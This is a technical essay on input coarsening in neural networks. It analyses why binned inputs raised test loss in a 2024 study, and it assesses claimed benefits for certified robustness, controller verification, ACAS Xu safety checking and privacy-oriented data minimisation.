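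A change of units can by itself produce the 2024 pattern only if the average token length differs between the training and test text, because otherwise both losses change by the same factor. For example, a loss of 0.72 bits per byte is 2.0 nats per token where tokens average 4 bytes, but 1.5 where they average 3, as they might in a language that the tokeniser handles less efficiently.

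## How can the cause be found in a given case?

The first step is to check that the difference is larger than chance would produce. The second is to find out whether the test loss rose because the network became worse at telling the classes apart or only because it became too confident. The third is to change one property of the inputs or the training at a time.

### Is the difference real?

Holding out a fifth of Sonar's 208 examples leaves about 42 for testing. If a network gets 80% of them right, the standard error of that figure is

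$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{42}}=0.062,$$

or about 6 percentage points. The network's true accuracy could easily be 70% or 90%.

Testing both networks on the same examples makes it easier to judge whether a difference in accuracy is due to chance, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect that difference. If there are six of these in a test set of 42, and the raw-input network gets four of them right, its accuracy is 4.8 points higher, but six tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven 69% of the time. The losses can be compared by subtracting one network's loss from the other's on each example and measuring how much these differences vary.

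Retraining on the same split averages out the effect of random starting weights, but as Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, the error from which examples happen to be in the test set stays the same. Ibias and colleagues ran their comparison ten times but seem to have divided the data only once. If they also used the same random seed each time, the runs on clean data were nearly identical.

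Eve and colleagues recommend drawing many random splits instead. They measure the benefit by how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise result. With 20 splits, this factor was about 4 for ridge regression on simulated data and reached about 11 on real images and text. A factor of 4 would make Sonar's 42 test examples equivalent to 168 and halve the standard error to about 3 points. This covers only the error from having few test examples, and results also vary because each training set is different.

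The splits overlap, so an ordinary significance test on them is far too optimistic. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, describe a standard correction. If $\bar d$ is the average difference between two models over $R$ splits, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the corrected statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac1R+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}.$$

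The uncorrected test has only $1/R$ under the square root. In one example, 50 splits that each hold out a tenth of the data give an average difference of 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 4. The uncorrected test gives a P-value of 0.000055, and the corrected test gives 0.091.

With a fifth of the data held out, 50 splits and the same standard deviation, the average difference would have to be about 4.2 points to reach the usual 5% threshold. Unlimited splits would only lower this to 3.9. Eve and colleagues saw the same limit in practice. More splits ranked models correctly more often, but didn't help confirm the ranking with a significance test. Small real differences on Sonar may be undetectable.

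Checking the individual splits can also help. When Eve and colleagues compared two language models, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most splits but had a slightly lower average because it occasionally failed to learn. A few failed runs could distort an average training loss in the same way.

All of this assumes that the examples are independent. Baygin and colleagues calculate that 600 brain recordings from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6 between recordings from the same person, provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Consecutive readings from one motor could also be correlated, so 102,000 accelerometer readings may provide less evidence than they seem to. Related readings should all go on the same side of a split.

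### Do loss and accuracy agree?

A single confident mistake can raise the average loss on a small test set. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, its loss on that example is 6.9, which adds 0.16 to the average over 42 examples. The mistake lowers accuracy by 2.4 points however confident the network was.

Networks tend to make more of these mistakes as training continues. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a number above 1 always lowers its training loss. This makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones on new data. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) finds that the resulting overconfidence is worst with small training sets, where the network's test accuracy is low but its confidence is still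 close to 100%.

*Overfitting Mechanism and Avoidance in Deep Neural Networks* (Salman and Liu, 2019) gives an example with four classes. Multiplying the network's outputs by 1.25 lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.42 if the favoured class is correct, but raises it from 2.55 to 2.92 if the least favoured class is correct. Salman and Liu also trained a network on handwritten digits until its validation loss was rising. The loss was still falling on the digits the network classified correctly, and the whole increase came from the ones it got wrong.

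Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, looked at individual examples in networks with three hidden layers of 100 units, fairly similar to the 2024 network. During training, the loss fell for the vast majority of validation images and rose for a small minority. The images with the highest final losses had been outliers for most of the training. Some of the network's weights grew over the same period. Accuracy held steady or improved slightly, even as the average loss rose.

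The choice of loss function matters too. In *Learning from few examples* (2022), a network learned to classify people's sex from photographs of the retina, and its validation loss rose in all three databases. The network was making a few confident mistakes. The rise disappeared with a loss function that penalised such mistakes less heavily.

Coarsening could raise the test loss just by helping the network fit the training data sooner, leaving it more time to become overconfident. The easiest check is to sort the test examples by loss. If removing the worst two or three closes the gap in average test loss between the raw and coarsened versions, the average is a poor guide to how the versions compare on the other examples.

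Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation if test accuracy also fell, because multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number doesn't change which output is largest. The 2024 study's statements about test accuracy conflict, so they don't show whether overconfidence is the whole explanation. On the small datasets, a few examples could account for any drop in accuracy.

#### Temperature scaling

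*Temperature scaling* corrects a network's confidence after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it after noticing that a network's test error on small photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss was getting worse. For a yes-or-no task, it divides the log-odds of every prediction by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$\log\frac{y'}{1-y'}=\frac1T\log\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

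A temperature $T$ above 1 moves all the probabilities towards 0.5. You choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on validation data, then apply it to the test predictions. Predictions stay on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change.

Suppose a network is 99.9% confident on all 42 test examples and gets 38 right. Its average loss is 0.66. A temperature of 3 lowers its confidence to 91%, close to its accuracy, and its loss to 0.31.

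*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides the test loss into *calibration error*, which the best possible adjustment of the network's probabilities would remove, and *refinement error*, which would remain. For cross-entropy, refinement error is the average entropy of the labels among examples that receive the same prediction. Collisions set a similar minimum for the training loss, but there the examples share an input instead of a prediction.

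The loss after temperature scaling is an estimate of refinement error, and the drop in loss from scaling is an estimate of calibration error. If the raw and coarsened networks have matching test losses after each is scaled with its own temperature, the coarsened network was only more overconfident. If a gap remains, the coarsened network is probably worse at separating the classes.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends the same adjustment when comparing models, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) shows that the ranking of two models can reverse after temperature scaling or after averaging several networks, especially when the labels are noisy.

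A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. Berta and colleagues prove that it is enough when the two classes are equally common and their log-odds follow bell curves that mirror each other, and that a constant must also be added when one class is more common. Choosing the temperature also requires validation data, and Sonar has little data to spare. In Berta and colleagues' tests on 196 tabular datasets, results were noisier on the small ones.

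### Changing one thing at a time

If the gap is real, the next step is to isolate its cause. The table lists the main tests and what each cause predicts.

| Possible cause | Test | Prediction if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat over many splits, with paired differences | The difference often changes sign |
| Overconfidence | Temperature-scale both networks | The gap in test loss closes |
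| Scale or distribution of the inputs | Give raw inputs the same scale and distribution, without binning | Unbinned inputs show the effect too |
| Labels used to choose the cut-points | Choose the cuts without labels, or by cross-fitting | Training loss rises and test loss falls |
| Easier memorising | Shuffle the training labels | Coarsened inputs still give a lower training loss |
| Extra weights | Code the same bins as single numbers and as one-hot columns | The effect is mainly in the one-hot version |
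| Faster fitting | Compare test losses at equal training loss | The gap in test loss closes |
| Too little regularisation | Tune it separately for each version | The gap in test loss closes |
| Lost information | Use larger and larger training sets | A gap in test loss remains |

Several of these explanations can be true together. For instance, larger input values might make a network fit faster, which might make it overconfident. Temperature scaling would then close the gap, but the scale of the inputs would still be the original cause.

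#### Scale without binning

For deciles coded 0 to 9, a comparison with unrounded ranks can separate the effect of binning from that of the change of scale. Each value is replaced with its rank among the training values, and the ranks are spread evenly from −0.5 to 9.5. Rounding these ranks to the nearest whole number gives the deciles. The unrounded ranks have almost the same mean and variance as the deciles but keep every distinct value, so any difference in results between the two versions comes from the rounding.

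There is no equivalent for a single cut, because an unbinned feature can't have only two values. The best substitute is to give the raw feature the same mean and variance as the binary one.

#### Labels and memorising

A researcher can test whether the ROC cuts overfit by training two networks on the same examples, one with cuts chosen using those examples' labels and the other with cuts chosen using the labels of a separate set. Comparing against median cuts is simpler but less exact, because it also changes where the cuts fall.

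One test is to shuffle the training labels, so that the network can beat chance in training only by memorising. If coarsened inputs still give a lower training loss than the original inputs after the same number of epochs, they make memorising easier. If they lower the training loss only with the true labels, the network may be learning real patterns faster, and the higher test loss needs another explanation.

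The labels have to be shuffled before every step that uses them. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, selecting features on the whole dataset produces 93.3% accuracy on random labels, compared with 51.7% when features are selected inside each training set. The same check would show whether test labels had influenced the cut-points.

#### Equal training loss

One can record both losses throughout training and plot test loss against training loss for each network, instead of comparing the two networks after 100 epochs. If coarsening only speeds up training, the two curves coincide, and the network trained on coarsened inputs is just further along.

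But a gap in test loss can remain even when scale is the only difference. In the earlier example with one useful direction and 20 small, noisy ones, the test loss with the original scales is 1.09 when the training loss reaches 0.817. With equal scales, and steps small enough to stop at the same training loss, the test loss is 1.17, because the model learns the noise at the same time as the signal instead of later. A remaining gap therefore shows that the networks learned different functions, but it doesn't prove that lost information was responsible.

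#### Regularisation and more data

Both versions should get the same number of attempts at tuning the weight penalty and stopping time, using only data from the training set. This tuning also keeps a double-descent peak from distorting the comparison. According to *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), choosing the penalty by error rate and then applying temperature scaling gives the lowest test error and well-calibrated predictions.

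If a gap remains after tuning, larger training sets can show whether it comes from variance or lost information. In the worked example with a straight line, the variance that ten one-hot bins add is 100 times their squared bias at 100 examples, equal to it at 10,000, and a tenth of it at 100,000. With very large samples, the remaining gap comes from the discarded information. In a network, that part of the gap may grow with more data, because the raw-input version can learn to use finer detail.

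Capała and colleagues give a formula for how much a bin's class shares vary by chance, which helps in choosing the training-set sizes. If two standard deviations should be no more than 10 percentage points, the full Sonar dataset has enough examples for two bins per feature, while deciles need 1,000 examples. A useful series of training sets would range from well below 1,000 examples to well above it.

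### An experiment for the 2024 result

Combining these tests in one experiment would largely settle why Ibias and colleagues saw lower training loss but higher test loss. They left the question to future work, and no one appears to have run such an experiment since.

It would keep their network and train it on eight versions of each dataset:

| Input | Values | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
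|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, scaled by minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | – | – |
| Unrounded ranks | −0.5 to 9.5 | Raw | Scale and distribution |
| Deciles | 0 to 9 | Unrounded ranks | Binning |
| Deciles, rescaled | 0 to 1 | Deciles, 0 to 9 | Scale |
| Deciles, one-hot | Ten columns of 0 and 1 | Deciles, rescaled | Form of the coding |
| Median cuts | 0 and 1 | Deciles, rescaled | Number of bins, mainly |
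| ROC cuts | 0 and 1 | Median cuts | Position of the cuts, including the use of labels |
| ROC cuts from a separate sample | 0 and 1 | ROC cuts | Reuse of the training labels |

For Sonar, Ionosphere and breast cancer, 50 random splits would require 1,200 short training runs, which would take little compute for a network this small. Each split should have new starting weights, shared by all the versions with the same number of inputs. The separate sample for the ROC cuts would use half the training data, so that comparison needs its own pair of networks, both trained on the other half.

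Higgs allows a much more precise test because it has enough data for many small training sets. Setting aside 20,000 examples for testing would reduce the standard error of an 80% accuracy to 0.3 points. The other 80,000 could supply 480 training sets of 166 examples, about the size of Sonar's. These sets don't overlap, so an ordinary paired test would be valid for that test set. The same 80,000 examples could instead make 80 training sets of 1,000, or eight of 10,000, to show how the effect changes with sample size.

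Since the 2024 study doesn't report its learning rate or training length, the experiment should try several of each, starting from the defaults in Keras, the software library used in the study. Every run should record training and test loss and accuracy after each epoch, along with the test loss after temperature scaling. Repeating part of the experiment with shuffled labels would measure how much the network memorises, and repeating it with tuned regularisation would show whether the effect still matters when networks are trained carefully.

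With this many comparisons, some will look impressive by chance. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86%, the best of them will score about 91% on a test set of 200. The main comparison should therefore be fixed in advance, and should probably be deciles against unrounded ranks. If both give a lower training loss and a higher test loss than the raw inputs, by similar amounts, the change of scale and distribution was enough to cause the effect. If only the deciles do, binning itself was responsible, and the comparison at equal training loss would show whether it changed what the network learned or only how fast.

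## What does coarsening buy in robustness, verification and privacy?

A network that receives only coarsened inputs gives the same answer for every input in a cell, so changing an input within its cell doesn't affect the answer. This can make the network more robust and much easier to verify. Coarsening also lets the people who supply the data reveal less about themselves.

Coarsening can also amplify small changes when they cross a boundary. With ten-year age bands, going from 40.1 to 49.9 changes nothing, but going from 39.9 to 40.1 changes the input by a whole band. Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly over ten equal bins, and each value can shift by up to 1% of the range. Values within 1% of the range on either side of the nine cut-points could then change bins, which is 18% of all values. With ten independent features, the chance that at least one could change bins is 86%. The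 2024 noise experiments relied on readings staying in the same interval, which is far more likely for one feature than for all of them at once. Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the network's answer, because the network may treat neighbouring cells alike, but coarsening doesn't ensure that it will.

### Image classifiers trained on intervals

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. For images, researchers usually let the attacker change every pixel value by up to some limit $\epsilon$, such as 2/255 of the brightness range. A robustness certificate has to cover every image within that limit (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a checking program can prove that the network classifies every permitted version correctly. *Verified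 error* is the remaining share.

Such proofs are difficult for ordinary networks, and networks trained to make them possible lose accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. It classified 88.67% of unaltered test images correctly, but within the time limit their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried. A second network of the same design, trained partly on provable bounds, reached 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 but only 79.21% ordinary accuracy.

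In *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) seem to avoid this drawback by coarsening. They divide the range of pixel values, from −1 to 1, into equal intervals at least $2\epsilon$ wide. The network receives the lower and upper ends of each pixel's interval instead of the pixel's exact value, and trains in the ordinary way. To verify an image, they convert the range of permitted changes into intervals and run the network on them. The method works for networks of any design, including one with 138 million weights.

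The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the largest of three convolutional networks, next to the best of the rival methods they tested.

| Largest change per pixel | Intervals: accuracy | Intervals: verified error | Best rival: accuracy | Best rival: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 86.19% | 13.81% | 62.50% | 48.20% |
| 8/255 | 86.12% | 13.88% | 43.26% | 70.35% |
| 16/255 | 85.88% | 14.12% | 33.03% | 78.03% |

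If these figures were certificates, the interval method's 86% at both 2/255 and 8/255 would be far above the best certified accuracies that Melis and colleagues list three years later, which are about 65% at 2/255 and 40% at 8/255. Their comparison doesn't include the interval method.

#### Does the guarantee hold?

For the interval method, accuracy and verified error add up to exactly 100% in every row. The same is true of the two smaller networks at all five sizes of change tested on CIFAR-10. So every image the network classified correctly also counted as robust. The rival method at 2/255 had an ordinary error of 37.5% and a verified error of 48.2%, because some correctly classified images could not be certified.

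This happens because the method assigns a range that straddles a boundary to whichever interval contains more of it. Suppose a pixel has value $x$, the boundary is at $b$, and the permitted range runs from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$. The part above the boundary has length $x+\epsilon-b$ and the part below has length $b-x+\epsilon$, so the part above is longer exactly when $x$ is above $b$. The range therefore always goes to the interval that contains the original pixel value, however large $\epsilon$ is, and the verification only repeats the ordinary test on the unaltered image.

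For example, suppose the boundary is at 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. A pixel with value 0.098 may range from 0.088 to 0.108, and this range is assigned to the lower interval. An attacker can raise the value to 0.101, and the network then receives the upper interval, which was not checked in the verification. Because the intervals are at least $2\epsilon$ wide, this attack changes the network's input by at least twice as much as it changes the pixel.

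Most pixel values could be close enough to a boundary for this to matter. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with intervals 0.025 wide. If pixel values were spread evenly and an attacker could change each by up to 2/255 on the same scale, about 62% of them could cross a boundary, or roughly 1,900 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker could then choose among about $2^{1900}$ coarsened images, but the verification checks only one of them.

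The paper claims sound and complete verification by running the network on a set of interval combinations for each image. This would be a valid proof if the set included every combination the attacker could produce, but the published algorithm returns only one. The reported verified errors are therefore ordinary test errors. The networks could still be fairly robust, since they may give neighbouring cells the same answer, but the reported errors don't establish this. Nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent attack on these networks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated an earlier coarsening defence against adversarial images, Buckman and colleagues' thermometer coding, by using smooth approximations of its steps to guide their attack.

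A smaller problem is that the method uses the test set to choose the coarsening. It tries several interval widths and keeps the one with the lowest verified error on the test images. This probably makes little difference, because there are only a few widths and thousands of test images.

#### A smoother loss surface?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that intervals smooth the *loss surface*, the training loss as a function of the network's weights. A smoother surface could make training easier, which might help explain why coarsening lowered the training loss in the 2024 study.

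Their argument is that intervals vary less than exact pixel values, which makes the gradient vary less too. But the reduction is tiny. If pixel values are spread evenly from −1 to 1, their variance is 1/3, and intervals of width $d$ lower the variance of each end to

$$\frac13-\frac{d^2}{12}.$$

With $d=0.025$, the variance falls by only 0.016%. The derivation also treats the whole network as a single linear layer. The experimental evidence is a picture of one small network's loss surface, which looks broader with intervals than without. This evidence isn't enough to show that coarsening generally makes networks easier to train.

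The results are more useful as a measure of how coarse an image can be before accuracy falls. In a small convolutional network with a different activation function, the error rose from 36.22% to 43.09% as $\epsilon$ went from 2/255 to 64/255. At the larger setting, the required interval width divides each pixel's range into at most four intervals. But the tables don't include the same networks trained on raw images, so the full effect of coarsening on error is unknown.

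### Controllers that act the same within each cell

A network that steers a vehicle or robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects its next input. To prove it is safe, engineers use *reachability analysis*. They start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and calculate every state the system could reach from them. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the system is safe from every starting state in the set.

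With an ordinary network, each state in the starting set may lead to a slightly different action. Analysis tools therefore replace the network with a simpler formula and a margin of error, which grows over successive steps. In an example from *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022), the margin on the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth.

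Their remedy is a fixed layer in front of the network that replaces each state variable with the lower and upper ends of its interval. The network then chooses the same action for every state in a cell. The analysis has three steps:

1. Split the current set of states along the cell borders.
2. Run the network once for each piece to get its exact action.
3. Calculate where the system's physics would take each piece under that action, allowing for error, and merge neighbouring results.

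For example, suppose two variables have cells 0.1 wide, and the current states run from 0.15 to 0.25 in one variable and from 0.15 to 0.30 in the other. This set touches four cells, so the network runs four times. The analysis includes the states on both sides of every border, which the image method did not. The physics and the merging still make it overestimate the reachable states a little, but it no longer has to approximate the network.

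Tian and colleagues tested this on seven simulated control tasks with two to six state variables, training four networks for each. Their tool proved that all 28 coarsened controllers reached their goals while avoiding unsafe regions. Two existing tools analysed ordinary controllers with the same architectures. Polar verified 24, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it could handle. The tools analysed different networks, so the results show that coarsened controllers are easier to verify, but not that the ordinary ones were unsafe.

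Network size hardly affected how long the analysis took. On the task with six variables, it took 15.4 seconds for a small network and 15.2 for a larger one, using a single processor core. Polar took 84 and 677 seconds respectively. But Polar was faster on some small networks, where the coarsened controllers had very narrow cells. Narrower cells generally mean more pieces to analyse, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

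The coarsened controllers also performed about as well as the ordinary ones. Tian and colleagues trained each case five times, and the rewards followed similar curves with and without coarsening. They report the rewards only as curves, so a small drop in reward would be hard to see. The curves also come from training, where the simulator keeps supplying new experience, so they can't show whether coarsening widened a gap between training and test performance.

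### Checking every possible input

If a network's input is divided into few enough cells, engineers can run the network on all of them. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for networks based on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. ACAS Xu's original two-gigabyte table of advice was too large for practical flight computers, so the system's developers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table.

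Jia and Rinard put a rounding layer in front of such a network. It rounds the distance to the other aircraft to one of 32 values, two angles to one of 41 values each, and the two aircraft's speeds to one of four values each. That makes

$$32\times41\times41\times4\times4=860{,}672$$

possible inputs. Running a small network on all of them took 0.38 seconds, and a larger one 0.87 seconds. The results can settle any rule about single decisions, such as which way to turn when another aircraft approaches from one side. One such rule involved only 60 inputs and took 0.002 seconds to check, whereas a conventional verifier needed 171 seconds for the larger network. Running the network also takes account of the computer's own rounding errors, which many verifiers ignore.

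The networks recommended the same action as the table for 96.87% and 98.54% of its entries. Rounding leaves the table's points unchanged, so these figures don't measure how it affects the advice between them, where it can shift an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. For evidence about those inputs, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which the nearest table entry gave effective advice.

Checking every cell quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With one cut per feature, Sonar has 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible cells, and checking them all at the speed of the small network would take about 16,000 years.

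Checking single decisions also doesn't prove that a whole flight is safe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) rounded the aircraft's relative positions, speeds and headings, then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether a flight could lead to it. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and a second aircraft that flies straight.

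Within a minute, Bak and Tran found near-collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one, the system's own aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. In encounters where the aircraft began at different altitudes, 150 million simulations produced no near-collision with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but Bak and Tran found one at 964 feet per second.

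Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system was safe when its own aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They point out that it doesn't prove the original system safe, because the two systems can give different advice in the same situation. Relying on such a proof therefore means keeping the rounding in the deployed system and accepting any loss of performance it causes.

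### Collecting less detailed data

Coarsening can also limit how much an organisation learns about people. European data protection law requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning, lists several ways to minimise data, including collecting fewer records, dropping features and adding noise. Another is to coarsen the data, for example by asking for an age range instead of an exact age. Privacy researchers call this "generalisation", a different sense of the word from how well a model performs on new data.

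If an organisation collects exact ages and coarsens them later, a breach in between can still expose the exact ages. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an organisation use a small sample of detailed records to choose the ranges, then ask everyone else only for their range, both when training the model and when using it. The paper counts at least 166 European fines for violations of data minimisation. In one case, a tax agency was fined €2.75 million for using applicants' citizenship to detect fraud when knowing whether they were residents would have worked as well.

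#### What does it cost in accuracy?

One example in the 2023 study replaced exact age, educational status and citizenship with an age group and the highest diploma, and the researchers call the loss of usefulness minimal. The loss can be much larger. Binning the mortgage records lowered the accuracy of nonlinear digital models by about 8 percentage points, though that binning was not done for privacy, so the figure is only a rough guide.

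*Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes a way to limit in advance how much coarsening changes a model's predictions. The method coarsens the inputs of an existing model and measures what share of its predictions stay the same. If the share is below a chosen threshold, the method restores features to full detail until the threshold is reached. If 95% of predictions stay the same, accuracy can't change by more than 5 percentage points on those examples. But the method uses the same test data to decide which features to restore, so a fair estimate of how much the final predictions change would need fresh data.

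#### Why coarse data are not anonymous

A coarse value can still reveal what a person wants to hide. Staab and colleagues give the example of a medical measurement with four possible values, where the first two mean that a patient needs medication. Grouping the first two and the last two reveals who needs it, but grouping the first with the fourth and the second with the third does not. Both groupings get the same score on a standard measure of lost information. If the model's task is to predict who needs medication, the revealing grouping is also the useful one, so choosing bins for accuracy can make the privacy problem worse.

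Several coarse features together can also single a person out. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 people and ten independent features, each with four equally filled bins. There are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible combinations of bins, and about 91% of the people would have one that nobody else shares. Someone who knew a person's ten ranges from another source could usually find that person's record and read anything else in it. Real features are correlated, so fewer people would be unique, but the correlations also make it easier for an attacker to guess exact values from coarse ones. Staab and colleagues therefore recommend judging privacy by how well such attacks succeed, and warn that counting the features collected ignores the true risk. They also note that researchers haven't settled whether the average risk or the worst case matters more.

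Finally, the trained model can leak information about its training data. In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which could itself be sensitive if everyone in the set had the same disease. A simple method is to guess that a record was in the set whenever the model classifies it correctly. If the model is right about every training example and 80% of new ones, and half of the records the attacker tries were in the training set, the guess is right 60% of the time. If coarsening lowered the accuracy on new examples to 70%, that would rise to 65%. Coarsening can therefore make this kind of attack easier when it widens the gap between training and test performance, as it did in the 2024 study, even though each record contains less detail.

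## When is the higher test loss acceptable in a deployed network?

A lower training loss does not help a network's users, because they give it new inputs. The higher test loss is acceptable only if simpler fixes fail to remove it and coarsening brings a practical benefit, such as steadier answers on noisy readings, a safety proof or less detailed personal data.

Several causes of the higher loss can be fixed without giving up the coarser inputs. If the cut-points depend on the training labels, cross-fitting or cutting at the median may remove the extra loss while keeping the same number of bins. If the network trained for too long, training can stop earlier, and if it fitted too much noise, a tuned weight penalty may be enough. Ibias and colleagues deliberately left their network untuned, so some of the extra test loss they saw was probably avoidable.

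### Weighing conditions by frequency and cost

For each condition the network will meet, such as clean or noisy inputs, let $w_i$ be the share of all inputs that arrive in that condition. Let $m_i$ be the share of those inputs on which the network misses a positive case, and $a_i$ the share on which it raises a false alarm. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_a$, the expected cost per input is

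$$\sum_i w_i\,(C_m m_i+C_a a_i),$$

and the network with the lowest expected cost is the one to deploy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends a closely related measure, *expected regret*, which subtracts the cost of the best possible decisions. That subtraction is the same for every network tested on the same cases, so it doesn't change their order. The paper also reviewed the measures that researchers use, and found that accuracy was the most common at two of three machine-learning conferences in 2024.

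Take an invented example in which all errors cost the same. A raw-input network is right on 92% of clean inputs and 78% of noisy ones, and a coarsened-input network on 90% and 86%. If a share $p$ of inputs are noisy, their overall accuracies in percent are

$$92-14p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 90-4p.$$

These are equal at $p=0.2$, so the coarsened network does better when more than 20% of inputs are noisy. In general, if the coarsened network does $a$ points worse on clean inputs and $b$ points better on noisy ones, the break-even share of noisy inputs is $a/(a+b)$.

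A gain under rare conditions seldom justifies a loss under common ones. If attackers tamper with 1% of inputs, a defence that lowers accuracy by 2 points on the other 99% would have to raise it by 198 points on the attacked inputs to offset the loss, and the most it could gain is 100. The defence could be worthwhile only if errors under attack did more harm than ordinary ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly says that any drop in accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable where attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm.

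#### When one error costs five times the other

The accuracies alone don't determine whether the higher test loss is acceptable if misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm. Suppose half of all cases are positive and the two networks make the errors below, which match the accuracies above. The last two columns give the total harm per 100 cases when the more harmful error counts as 5 and the other as 1.

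| Network and inputs | Misses per 100 cases | False alarms per 100 cases | Cost if misses are dearer | Cost if false alarms are dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, clean | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Raw, noisy | 11 | 11 | 66 | 66 |
| Coarsened, clean | 7 | 3 | 38 | 22 |
| Coarsened, noisy | 9 | 5 | 50 | 34 |

If misses do more harm than false alarms, the network with coarser inputs is the better choice only when more than 47% of inputs are noisy. If false alarms do more harm, it is the better choice even when every input is clean, despite its lower accuracy.

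The table keeps each network's decision threshold fixed, but a fair comparison would first adjust both thresholds. When a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to act on any case whose probability of being positive is above 1/6. A heavily coarsened network, such as one limited to the accelerometer data's 16 cells, may produce too few different probabilities for a suitable threshold to exist.

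#### Does a higher cross-entropy mean worse decisions?

It need not, because cross-entropy mixes together decisions with very different costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. The best threshold is then $c$, provided the probabilities are accurate. If a network gives a positive example the probability $y$, it misses that example at every threshold above $y$, and each miss costs $1-c$ on this scale. The cross-entropy on the example can be written as

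$$-\ln y=\int_y^1(1-c)\,\frac{1}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

Log loss adds up the harm from errors over all decision thresholds $c$, with a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ that grows without limit near 0 and 1. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls this weighting pathological because it rewards good performance in situations where one type of error does almost no harm. Accuracy has the opposite fault of treating both types as equally harmful.

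For a positive example with a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and a third of that comes from decision thresholds that are appropriate when a miss is 99 to 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the probability to 0.1 would cut the loss to 2.3. But if a miss is only five times as bad, both probabilities are below the threshold of 1/6, so the network misses the example either way. A higher test loss made up of such cases doesn't make the network's decisions worse.

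Poor confidence estimates near the decision threshold lead to worse decisions. Suppose missing a positive case does 5 units of harm and acting on a negative one does 1, so acting is better when the probability of a positive is above 1/6. If a network gives 100 cases a probability of 0.1 when 25 of them are positive, all of them are left alone, which does 25 × 5 = 125 units of harm. Acting on all of them would do 75. Accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 can't reveal this problem, because it would be the same if the network gave these cases the correct probability of 0.25.

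### Is a noise-trained network better?

If a developer coarsens inputs to make a network robust to noise, the ordinary raw-input network is too weak a baseline. The developer could instead add random noise to the raw inputs during training, so that the network learns to handle it.

In the invented example, suppose that a raw-input network trained with noise is right on 91% of clean inputs and 85% of noisy ones. The ordinary network is best when fewer than 12.5% of inputs are noisy, the noise-trained network is best between 12.5% and 50%, and the coarsened network is best only above 50%. Without the noise-trained network, the coarsened one would be best above 20%.

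Analog chips save energy but add noise to every calculation. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (Wang, Borras and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for such chips, using either low-precision numbers (*quantisation*) or added noise. It measured the noise level at which accuracy fell halfway from its peak to chance.

| Network | Ordinary training | Best quantised version | Noise training |
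|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.154 | 0.230 | 2.957 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 3.023 |

Quantisation improved robustness a little, but it lowered VGG-11's peak accuracy from 87.7% to 78.3%. Noise training improved robustness far more, and quantising a noise-trained network made it no more robust.

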